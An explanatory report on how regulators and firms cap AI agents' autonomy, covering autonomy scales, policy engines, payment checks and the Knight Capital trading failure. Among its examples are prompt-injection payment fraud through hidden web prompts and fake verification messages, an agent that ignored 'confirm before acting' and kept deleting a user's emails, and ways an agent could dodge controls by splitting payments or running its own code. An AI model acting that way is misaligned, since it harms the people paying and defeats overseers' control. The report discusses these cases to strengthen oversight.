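# Limits on AI Agents' Autonomy in Regulated Sectors, and Why Some Rules Forbid Automatic Execution

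## What it means to cap an AI agent's autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, as well as producing text. For example, an agent with access to a company's accounts can pay an invoice, while a chatbot can only tell the bookkeeper that it looks correct. Regulators and firms limit how much an agent may do before a person steps in when it works in banking, securities trading, medicine, insurance or industrial control, because a wrong action in these sectors can harm people's finances, health or rights.

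The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that there is no consensus on what an agent is. It instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action, over several steps, toward a goal that a user sets. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, more simply defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Both definitions focus on action, as do most of the rules.

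Automatic execution means that an action takes effect without a person deciding on that particular action. Even if a company chose the agent, wrote its instructions and set its budget, the agent's payment to a supplier is automatic if nobody decides on that specific payment. An autonomy cap is the highest level of autonomy that the rules allow an agent for a given kind of action, whatever the agent is able to do. An execution ban is a rule that never lets a given kind of action take effect automatically.

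Caps come from statutes, regulators' guidance and company policy. A governance mode is the set of rules in force in a sector, jurisdiction or firm that together set the cap for each kind of action. The same software may therefore be allowed to pay bills unattended at one company but only to draft payments at another.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers ranked degrees of automation long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied undersea vehicles whose arms and sensors a remote operator could control directly or hand over in part to a computer. Their scale had ten levels, from the person in charge at the bottom to the computer in charge at the top. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces a line from that scale through the SAE levels of driving automation, which regulators and carmakers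 rely on, to recent scales for AI.

A single scale of autonomy can't show which parts of a task a machine performs. Later researchers separated gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, since a machine can do all of one and none of another. For example, a system might read every document in an archive without help but have no way to sign a contract.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank agents by what the user still has to do. They keep the model, tools, computer and request the same and vary only the user's role. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

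- As an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report on demand.
- As a collaborator, the user edits a plan that the agent has drafted, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time.
- As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and does the work. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take over.
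- As an approver, the user deals with the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs sign-off on a consequential action.
- As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision because the same software can run at any of these levels. They also propose capping it with "autonomy certificates". A developer would submit an agent to an outside body, with evidence that it does not exceed a given level. The body would test the agent and certify the maximum level at which it may operate with a specific set of tools in a specific environment. A developer who added a tool would have to renew the certificate.

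The five roles are hard to apply to laws, however, because they describe a user's part in a whole task, while a law usually governs single actions such as a payment, a prescription or a refusal. Roles near both ends of the scale also involve approval. An operator approves every action the agent suggests, while an approver sees only the few that somebody has marked as consequential. A statute that required "human approval" without further detail could fit either role.

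*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) ranks agents by their authority over the action, in four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. Han devised the levels for finance, but they suit other regulated work equally well, and this report uses them throughout. The table gives some of Han's examples.

| | Assist | Recommend | Act with approval | Act autonomously |
|---|---|---|---|---|
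| Lending | Retrieve credit data | Recommend loan terms | Issue approved terms | Approve, deny or price loans |
| Trading | Retrieve market data | Propose trades | Submit approved orders | Execute trades and adapt |
| Wealth management | Surface information | Recommend an allocation | Carry out an approved rebalancing | Rebalance the portfolio alone |

The underlying model may be identical in every column, but in Han's account, the evidence that the firm must keep increases from left to right. If an agent only summarizes an applicant's file, a loan officer makes the decision and can explain it. Once the agent can refuse the loan, the bank must be able to reconstruct the refusal, possibly months later and after the supplier has updated the model.

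Other recent scales divide autonomy at similar points. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has one level for agents that can only analyze and propose, one for agents that proceed after human approval, and one for agents that act alone within bounds. It adds a higher level for agents that delegate authority to other agents. Han's scale includes these agents under "act autonomously".

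### One invoice at four levels

Suppose a manufacturer orders 100 pumps at €120 each. The supplier sends an invoice for €12,000, but the warehouse received only 90 pumps, so the company owes €10,800. Accounts departments catch such errors with a three-way match, in which they compare the invoice line by line with the purchase order and the goods receipt. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a version of this task among its tests for agents, in which the warehouse corrects a goods receipt to account for rejected units, and an invoice that used to match no longer does.

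At the assist level, the agent extracts the figures and lays the three documents side by side. A clerk compares them, decides what the company owes and makes the payment. If the agent misreads 90 as 100, the clerk starts from a wrong figure but has the receipt at hand and compares the documents before paying.

At the recommend level, the agent also does the matching and advises paying €10,800. The clerk still decides and enters the payment. A mistake by the agent at this level leads to bad advice, so if it misses the discrepancy, a clerk who trusts it may pay the full €12,000. *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), describes this as an indirect harm, since the agent worsens a human decision without executing anything itself.

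When the agent may act with approval, it prepares the payment order in the banking software and carries it out if the clerk approves. Unlike at the recommend level, the clerk can pay without handling the figures, so one click can turn the agent's error into a transfer. Approval gives less protection when automation bias is strong, meaning that people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

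An agent that acts autonomously matches an invoice and pays it. No one approves the payment first, though a clerk may later see it in a log. If the agent makes a mistake, the money has already been paid, and the agent can repeat the mistake on every similar invoice until someone notices. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), simulated sellers asked agents to pay a second time for data they had already bought, and the agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. These were small online purchases, but an agent handling a duplicate invoice must also recognize that it has already paid. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) records deliberate fraud, in which attackers hid instructions in websites that led agents to make unauthorized payments.

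Processing an invoice takes several steps, and each can have its own cap. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists invoice capture, validation, duplicate detection, payment proposal and payment execution as separate functions. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, describes a design in which the agent checks the invoice, flags mismatches and prepares a booking or approval proposal. The agent cannot release a payment above a threshold on its own, and it cannot change the supplier master data at all. The ban on changing master data makes sense because those records typically hold the supplier's bank details, and a wrong account number misdirects every later payment to that supplier, not just one.

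### Approving, deciding and keeping AI out

A rule can prevent automatic execution by requiring a person to approve what the agent has prepared, by requiring a person to make the decision, or by keeping AI out of the task altogether. These three kinds of rule are easy to confuse, but they leave the agent very different amounts of work.

IMDA's framework includes company examples of each kind. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. For about 30 percent of them, such as failed connections between systems, the cap is "act with approval". The agent finds the probable cause and proposes a fix, and a qualified engineer must sign off before anything executes. The engineer can refuse, but the agent is the one that works out the solution.

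Bank of Singapore, a subsidiary of OCBC, limits its AI agents to making recommendations. The agents read tax submissions, property documents and company reports, then draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They run only when a predefined workflow starts them, and staff make all credit, onboarding and risk decisions.

Dayos bars the agent from a further 10 percent of its IT requests, including security changes and the release of new software into live use. The agent may not work on these even at the assist level, where it would diagnose the problem or draft a fix. Dayos says it plans to reassess some of these actions as safeguards improve.

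If the rule requires approval, the clerk can click "approve" on the €10,800 that the agent calculated for the pumps. If the rule reserves the decision for a person, the clerk has to judge what the company owes, though the agent may fetch the papers and suggest a figure. If the rule excludes AI, nobody may give the agent the invoice.

The line between approving and deciding is the hardest of these to enforce, because both can appear in a log as just a name and a time. Even at Bank of Singapore, the reviewers' task includes the "final validation and approval" of a draft. A person is deciding only if they have the information, authority and time to reach a different answer. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with regulated work, points out that data protection and AI law can cap autonomy by reserving certain decisions for people, and that low autonomy in high-stakes work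 is often intentional rather than a sign of weak technology. If a firm asks only for a click when the law reserves a decision for a person, it has in effect moved that decision to the software. But a firm that reads an approval requirement as a ban on AI gives up an agent that might have noticed the ten missing pumps.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when each action needs a person's approval before it takes effect. A human is "on the loop" when the agent acts alone while a person watches and can stop it. Both terms are prominent in the debate over robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) applied "in the loop" to weapons that select targets and deliver force only on a human command, "on the loop" to weapons that do this while an operator oversees them and can override them, and "out of the loop" to weapons that need no human input. Human Rights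 Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) observed that the US Defense Department's directive called on-the-loop weapons "human-supervised".

On the four-level scale, a human in the loop corresponds to "act with approval", and a human on the loop to "act autonomously". An execution ban therefore requires a human in the loop. A clerk who watches payments go out and could halt them does not satisfy the ban, because the clerk has not approved any of the payments.

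Human Rights Watch also classed a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but their supervision was too limited to matter. That standard applies just as well to payments, where a clerk with a stop button and 4,000 payments an hour to watch would be out of the loop.

As users gain experience with an agent, they tend to move from approving each action toward watching it work. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Newer users let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in around 9 percent of turns against 5 percent for beginners, which suggests that many of them were still paying attention. Across Anthropic's wider business traffic, 73 percent of tool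 calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", a looser standard than approval of each action. The data are weak evidence about banks or hospitals, because they come from late 2025 and early 2026, a model classified them, and nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. But they do show that users will often switch off an approval step if they can, so a cap that depends on approval has to prevent them from doing so.

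### Reversibility, size of loss and speed

Anyone setting a cap has to consider whether the agent's mistakes can be undone. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can reschedule them after an error, with one that sends emails to outsiders. It also warns that a change becomes hard to reverse once it triggers obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Zheng and colleagues classify a coding agent's work as reversible, since a developer can roll back its changes to the source code, but not the work of an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process. Payments fall in between, because an honest supplier will return a duplicate payment but a thief will keep the money.

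The size of the possible loss matters because human review costs money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends choosing the level of autonomy separately for each class of task, at the point where expected harm and review cost balance. In its simplest form, reviewing an action is worthwhile when

*p × L > c*

where *p* is the probability that the review prevents a loss, *L* is the size of that loss and *c* is the cost of the review. If checking the pump invoice costs €20 and the overcharge is €1,200, review pays for itself as long as it catches such an error more than once in 60 invoices.

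Human review of very small payments costs far more than it can save, even if every payment is fraudulent and the reviewer catches them all. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) measured a median payment by AI agents of $0.007 and found that one human review costs 143 times as much, or about a dollar. Small losses can still add up, since an agent that makes the same faulty payment 100,000 times loses $700. A hard limit, meaning a fixed bound that software enforces before an action goes through, is a better way to cap the total than approving each payment.

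The formula works best when *L* is a financial loss. It is of little use when *L* is an injury or the loss of a legal right. A legislature may also require a person to make a decision even where review costs more than it saves.

Speed determines what kind of human involvement is possible. An invoice due in 30 days can easily wait an hour for a clerk's approval, but an opportunity that lasts less than a second will be gone before anyone can approve it. A person on the loop may see an unauthorized action only after the harm is complete. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for people to catch such actions in real time, and that requiring continuous approvals causes alert fatigue. Dayos therefore scored each type of IT request on severity, reversibility, and whether step-by-step human review was realistic. It rated password resets and similar requests, about 60 percent of the total, as minor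 and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.

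## How a firm sets a cap and enforces it in software

ExxonMobil limits an AI agent's autonomy by rating what the agent can do and then, separately, choosing how much of that to permit. In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues described this procedure, which extends an AI risk process that the company had already run for two years with questionnaires and trained risk advisers. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs approval first. In their view, scales modeled on those for self-driving cars often treat ability and permission as a single progression.

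### Capability and permission

The framework rates capability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5. Each capability level has a highest permission level.

| Capability | What the agent can do | Highest permission | What the agent may do at that permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Return a result when called, such as recognizing a pattern | A1 | Carry out one limited task each time a person calls it |
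| C2 | Reason well enough to advise, for example on maintenance | A2 | Recommend, while people carry out every action |
| C3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined | A3 | Carry out a series of steps under supervision |
| C4 | Plan and finish open-ended work from a goal | A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of single steps |
| C5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | A5 | Make and carry out decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

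On the four-level scale, A1 is close to "assist" and A2 to "recommend", while A4 and A5 are both forms of "act autonomously". A3 only partly matches "act with approval", because an agent at A3 may also act without approval if someone can undo the action or other safeguards limit the harm. A company that caps an agent at A3 has therefore not imposed an execution ban.

A3 therefore gives an agent more freedom when people can reverse its actions. A coding agent could commit changes without approval, because developers can roll them back. An agent that sends commands to a chemical plant would need approval or another safeguard before each command, even if the two agents were equally capable.

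### Stepping down to an acceptable level

To set the cap, reviewers work downward from the agent's capability:

1. They assess the agent's capability level.
2. They take the highest permission which that level allows, so an agent at C4 starts at A4.
3. They ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist.
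4. If the risk is too high, they lower the permission by one level and ask again.
5. If the risk is still too high at A1, the company does not deploy the agent and redesigns the project.

The third step requires most of the judgment, and Zheng and colleagues leave it to a company's existing risk assessment, so two companies could follow the same procedure with the same agent and set different caps. Because the procedure starts at the highest level, reviewers need a reason to lower the cap, although Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to end up between A1 and A3.

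ExxonMobil applied the procedure to an agent that repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When an employee asks it to find and fix missing data, a supervising agent passes the work to specialized agents that locate the gap, read the logs to find its cause and start a "backfill" job to restore the missing records. Each specialized agent rates only C3, but the system as a whole rates C4 because together the agents can plan and complete work from a general goal.

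A C4 rating allows A4, but ExxonMobil chose A3. A faulty backfill job can corrupt other systems that use the data, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential actions. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough because staff can compare the repairs with reliable data and reverse them. But they also note that a faulty job can lower data quality silently, and staff can only reverse an error they have noticed. The company could also run the system at A2, with people carrying out the repairs it recommends.

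A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3, but the company allows it only to advise, at A2. Engineers have no independent record to check its conclusions against, and they cannot correct a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well.

### Checking each action before it runs

A written cap has no effect unless something enforces it. The simplest method is to put the cap in the agent's instructions, but the agent may not follow them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

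Taking a tool away is more reliable, since an agent with no payment tool cannot make payments. But if the agent needs the tool to pay one supplier, simple access control also lets it pay anyone else, in any amount.

A policy engine allows finer control. It is software outside the model that checks each proposed action against fixed rules before the action runs. To move money, a language model produces a structured request, such as "send €10,800 to this account", which other software carries out. The engine intercepts the request and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Because the engine runs separately, a malicious email that misleads the model does not change the rules. Singapore's guidance also recommends rule-based controls, and brokers apply similar limits to stock orders before the orders reach an exchange.

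*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system in which each agent has a signed credential that lists the types of action it may take and their limits, for example $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. A policy engine checks that the credential is active, that it covers the action and that the request is within the limits. The engine refuses the action if it cannot find a matching policy or if the service is down. A decision takes a median of 53 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model typically needs. The published algorithm can also refer an action to a person, but the reference software did not yet implement that step and could only allow or deny.

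A firm also has to decide what happens when its rules conflict. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) applies the strictest verdict. For instance, an agent might be allowed to issue refunds up to a limit, while the owner's rules require a manager to review some of them. The manager's approval satisfies the review rule but cannot raise the limit. By contrast, *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, approves a payment if any of the agent's active policies permits it. This lets a firm keep separate budgets for different suppliers, but a loose policy can allow a payment that a strict one would block. The protocol therefore requires a person to authorize any change that broadens an agent's permissions.

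### Why checking logs is not enough

A firm can also apply the same rules to an agent's logs after it has acted. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that this can detect a violation but cannot prevent one. A nightly check of the logs might show that an agent paid an invoice twice, but by then the supplier has the money.

Log checks are still useful. If a provider shares an agent's logs but does not let customers intercept its actions, a firm renting that agent has no other option. Log checks also help firms test new rules. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a rule in a "flag only" mode first, in which the engine records what it would have blocked but lets the action proceed, so the firm can see whether the rule would stop legitimate work.

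Even an engine that checks actions before they happen can block only those that pass through it. An agent that can write and run its own code might bypass the engine and contact the bank's systems directly. A firm therefore has to restrict the agent's ability to run code, or confine that code to an environment where the engine can still intercept the agent's actions.

### Rules about sequences of actions

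Some actions look harmless on their own but can cause harm in combination. An agent may have good reasons to read a customer database and to email an outside company, but an email sent after reading the database may leak customer data. A rule that checks only the email cannot distinguish a leak from ordinary correspondence.

The problem also arises between agents. Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial company that separates its advisory staff from its traders to keep confidential news of deals from influencing trades. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, together they have breached that separation, even if each acted within its own permissions. To catch this, the engine has to keep a shared record of which agents have seen which kinds of data. Most rules don't require the full history, only a few facts such as the most sensitive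 data an agent has read so far and whether a person has given approval.

A rule based only on the order of events could block an afternoon email because the agent read an unrelated secret file that morning. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) instead track which earlier events may have influenced each action. One of their rules blocks a message to an outsider if the message depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. The same agent can still email a summary of a public document.

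In other cases, the right limit cannot be set until the agent has started work. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, use the example of a person who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The agent must look up the payee and the amount. Their engine requires the agent to list the recent transactions first, then lets it send money only to a sender on that list and only in the amount received. A separate language model writes this rule from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material, so an attacker cannot plant instructions in the rule. However, the rule may be wrong if the model misreads the request.

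### Proof from an independent source

Other rules depend on facts that an agent's request and history cannot establish, such as whether new software has passed its tests. The agent may report that the tests passed, but it could be mistaken, or an attacker could have manipulated it.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an agent should have to collect proof from independent sources before taking an irreversible action. The proposal is modeled on prescriptions for controlled drugs, which require evidence such as a valid license, however good the physician's reasoning is. To release software, an agent first declares the action and receives a unique identifier for it. It then requests signed statements from the testing system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse old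 evidence, and altering a statement invalidates its signature.

The policy engine verifies the statements and applies a fixed rule, which might require that the tests passed, at least two people approved the code and the scanner found no serious vulnerabilities. If any statement is missing, the engine blocks the release. The agent can plan its work in any way, but it never has the authority to release the software.

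A signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true, so a hacked testing system could still approve broken software. Facts can also change between the check and the action, which is why the statements expire. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could pursue a harmful goal through steps that each have valid proof. Gathering the proof also adds delay and engineering work, which may be excessive for routine actions.

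### One payment through the check

Suppose the manufacturer that received 90 pumps instead of 100 puts its accounts agent behind a policy engine. The agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list. Any payment above €10,000 needs the finance manager's approval, which covers that payment only and expires after an hour. The agent has matched the documents correctly and tries to pay €10,800.

1. The agent submits a request with the supplier's name, account number, invoice number and amount. The engine intercepts it before anything reaches the bank.
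2. The engine looks for the supplier and account number on the approved list, which the agent cannot edit. If a forged invoice had led the agent to enter a thief's account, the engine would block the payment here.
3. The engine compares the amount with the threshold. Since €10,800 is above €10,000, it holds the payment and notifies the manager. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the details of the request.
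4. The manager reviews the invoice and approves it. The approval contains the hash, an expiry time and the manager's digital signature.
5. The agent submits the request again. The engine confirms that the hash matches, that the signature is valid and that the approval is neither expired nor already used. It then releases the payment and marks the approval as used.

If the agent changed the amount to €12,000 after the manager approved it, the hash would no longer match and the engine would block the payment. It would also block a second payment under the same approval.

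*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent prepares a $75,000 payment under a policy that requires approval above $50,000. The agent's memory shows that the company has paid this vendor before, but that does not count as approval. The engine holds the payment until a finance approver signs off, and its records link the original refusal to the later release.

An agent could get around these rules by splitting the €10,800 into two payments of €5,400, each below the threshold. A limit on total payments to a supplier over a day or week would catch this. *AESP* includes cumulative limits among its eight checks, along with a review of first payments.

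The other gap is that these checks might not catch the supplier's original error. If the agent had overlooked the ten missing pumps and requested €12,000, the supplier would still be on the approved list, and a hurried manager might approve the full amount. The company could close this gap by requiring a signed statement from the warehouse system of how many pumps arrived. The engine would then multiply 90 by the agreed price of €120 and refuse to pay more than €10,800. That limit would be correct only if the warehouse had counted correctly.

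### How well these checks work

There is little evidence from companies that use such systems. Zheng and colleagues describe two deployed agents but give no figures on errors or on how often supervisors stepped in. Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, and two of them work for Kyvvu, which develops a policy engine. Salfeld-Nebgen built a proof of concept. Kaul and colleagues designed a benchmark but left its results for a later release. Sure's payment case is an illustration rather than an account of a real customer.

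Uchibeke's *APort Vault* (2026) is the most direct test of payment rules. People competing for prizes wrote 4,371 attacks on a payment agent in a simulated bank, and Uchibeke replayed them against 14 models. Where the rules allowed only certain recipients, the models acting alone paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs. With a policy engine in place, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a permitted payment. In 112 of the 140 failures, the attacker had inserted a fake message saying that a verification tool had already approved the recipient. These messages did not affect the engine, which checked the actual recipient against the list.

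The test is good evidence that an approved-payee list works when the list is correct and every payment goes through the check. It does not show that the permitted payments were legitimate, because an attacker may have prompted them too. Uchibeke also did not test any ordinary payments, so the results cannot show how often the engine would obstruct them. He founded the company that develops the engine, though he released the data for others to check.

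Rules on sequences have had more mixed results. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether their rules still left a way to carry out the attack. The rules blocked 93 to 95 percent of attacks on a benchmark of short tasks. On a benchmark of longer tasks, where the attacks used tools that the agent needed for its work, they blocked 65 percent, compared with 32 percent for a simple list of permitted tools. Agents completed nearly as many tasks as they did without rules, but the longer tasks took about 11 minutes on average instead of 9. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of text. For example, a rule can limit an agent to writing one summary of job interviews, but it cannot easily detect whether the agent has changed a rejection into a recommendation to hire.

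Fixed rules can also be too cautious. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) compared policy engines with two people who independently judged 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulation. The two agreed on every case, and the engines were more conservative. A language model came closer to the human judgments. But a firm that replaced its fixed rules with a model would lose the assurance that identical requests get identical answers, which auditors need to reconstruct a decision.

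A firm can avoid some wrongful refusals by sending more actions to a person for review. A sample policy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* does this for every order, payment and deletion that a user requests, because these actions are irreversible, but this creates a queue of actions awaiting review. Review protects the firm only if the reviewers catch the mistakes. In Yan's experiment, some participants set standing rules for a simulated agent, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent then carried out 148 actions that went beyond what they had requested, and participants had approved 133 of them.

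## Automatic stock trading within hard limits

Computer programs have bought and sold stocks for decades without a person approving each order, and both US and EU law allow this. On the four-level scale, these programs act autonomously. Regulators rely mainly on hard limits, which the broker's software applies to every order before it reaches an exchange. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital lacked such limits, and a software fault caused trades over about 45 minutes that cost the firm over $460 million.

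### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed stocks. One of its systems, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

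SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

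In July 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors that would start on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes/no setting on an order, to activate the new code. From 27 July they installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed. An order with the flag would run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

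The first warnings were 97 emails that an internal system sent to Knight staff from about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. They mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

When flagged orders reached the eighth server, it began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not relay this to SMARS. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

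Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but no software enforced it. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The people supervising the system could not find the cause quickly, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

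Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

### The US Market Access Rule

The SEC had adopted this rule, numbered 15c3-5, almost two years before the failure, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must reject an order if:

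- it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit;
- its price or size is outside set bounds, either alone or combined with other orders over a short period;
- it appears to duplicate another order; or
- the customer may not trade that security.

The rule sets no dollar amounts, so each broker chooses limits that are "appropriate" for its business. The broker must keep the financial limits under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund that trades through it cannot raise its own limit or replace the broker's checks with its own software. Barring an accounts agent from editing the list of approved suppliers follows the same principle.

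The broker must also review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's review achieved little because its compliance staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on test data. Knight fixed that system without checking whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

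### The EU's rules on trading algorithms

In the EU, Article 17 of MiFID II, the main law on financial markets, governs algorithmic trading. The European Commission adopted the detailed requirements in 2016 as a technical standard known as RTS 6, published as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

RTS 6 covers more of an algorithm's development and use than the US rule does. A firm must test an algorithm separately from its live systems before using it to place orders, and a person chosen by senior management must authorize its release. The firm must also set initial limits on how many securities the algorithm trades, the value of its orders and the number of venues it uses. Every year, the firm must test whether its systems can handle twice their highest message and trading volumes of the past six months.

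During trading, the firm's software must block orders with unusual prices, values or sizes, and limit how many messages it sends to an exchange. An "execution throttle" counts how many times a strategy has run. After a set number, it disables the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on.

The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. To cancel the right ones, the firm must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. In a 2017 answer to firms, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) called an effective kill function essential, particularly when an algorithm does not behave as expected. But a kill function cannot reverse completed trades, and canceling orders is not enough if the algorithm keeps sending new ones. RTS 6 therefore separately requires firms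 to plan how to shut down the algorithm itself.

Several of these requirements address weaknesses that the SEC found at Knight:

| Weakness at Knight | Requirement in RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked the installation on the eighth server | A designated person reviews material changes before they go live |
| Power Peg repeated the same action without limit | A throttle disables the system after a set number of executions |
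| No software enforced the $2 million limit | Software blocks orders that could breach the firm's risk limits |
| The monitoring tool sent no alerts | The system sends an alert within five seconds of a relevant event |

Under these rules, a person approves the release of an algorithm but not its individual orders. If the software blocks an order, the firm may override the block only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated person must authorize it.

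After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms used these controls. They found that most firms had them, but practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore distinguishes "hard blocks" from "soft blocks". A trader cannot override a hard block, even by changing the limit or splitting the order. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can continue. ESMA recommends requiring an active step to override it, such as entering the order details again. This takes more thought than clicking "approve", so it may reduce automation bias.

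ESMA also treats trading as algorithmic even when a person authorizes each order, if software chose the price, timing or size. The rules on algorithmic trading, including the hard limits, therefore still apply.

### How limits contain a fault

A limit on a firm's total position also limits how much a fault can cost. If the firm has to close all the positions that a faulty program has built up, its loss is

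*loss = G × m*

where *G* is the total value of the positions and *m* is the fraction of that value lost in closing them. Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion and cost it $460 million, so *m* was about 7 percent. If software had enforced the $2 million limit on the account, the same percentage loss would have been about $140,000. The actual loss would probably have been smaller still, because a smaller position moves prices less. However, Knight also used this account for other positions, so an enforced limit might have interrupted legitimate trading.

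A cap on the size of each order would not have stopped Power Peg, whose trades averaged about 100 shares. ESMA expects firms to also add up the child orders and stop when the total reaches the size of the parent order. This check would have stopped Power Peg once it had filled its first parent order. A limit must also count orders that the firm has sent but the exchange has not yet executed. Otherwise, a fast program can send far more orders than the limit allows before the first trades are reported back.

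Requiring a person to approve each order would also have prevented the loss, but it would have ended this type of trading, in which a router splits orders among exchanges in fractions of a second. Knight's system made nearly 1,500 trades per second during the failure. Hard limits let a firm keep this speed and accept a small, known loss if something goes wrong. However, the risk of a single fault repeating thousands of times is also a reason to ban automatic execution.

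Limits on price and size do not catch every kind of harm. A trader can mislead others by "spoofing", which means placing orders they intend to cancel to create a false impression of demand. Each order may be well within the limits. RTS 6 requires separate surveillance software to look for such patterns, but the software's alerts may arrive as late as the next trading day.

### From trading programs to language-model agents

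A conventional trading program produces an order with a few fields, such as the stock, the quantity, the price and whether to buy or sell. The broker's software can check these fields the same way when a language model produces the order. If an agent misreads a news story and tries to buy $50 million of stock for a customer with a $10,000 limit, the software rejects the order regardless of why the agent sent it.

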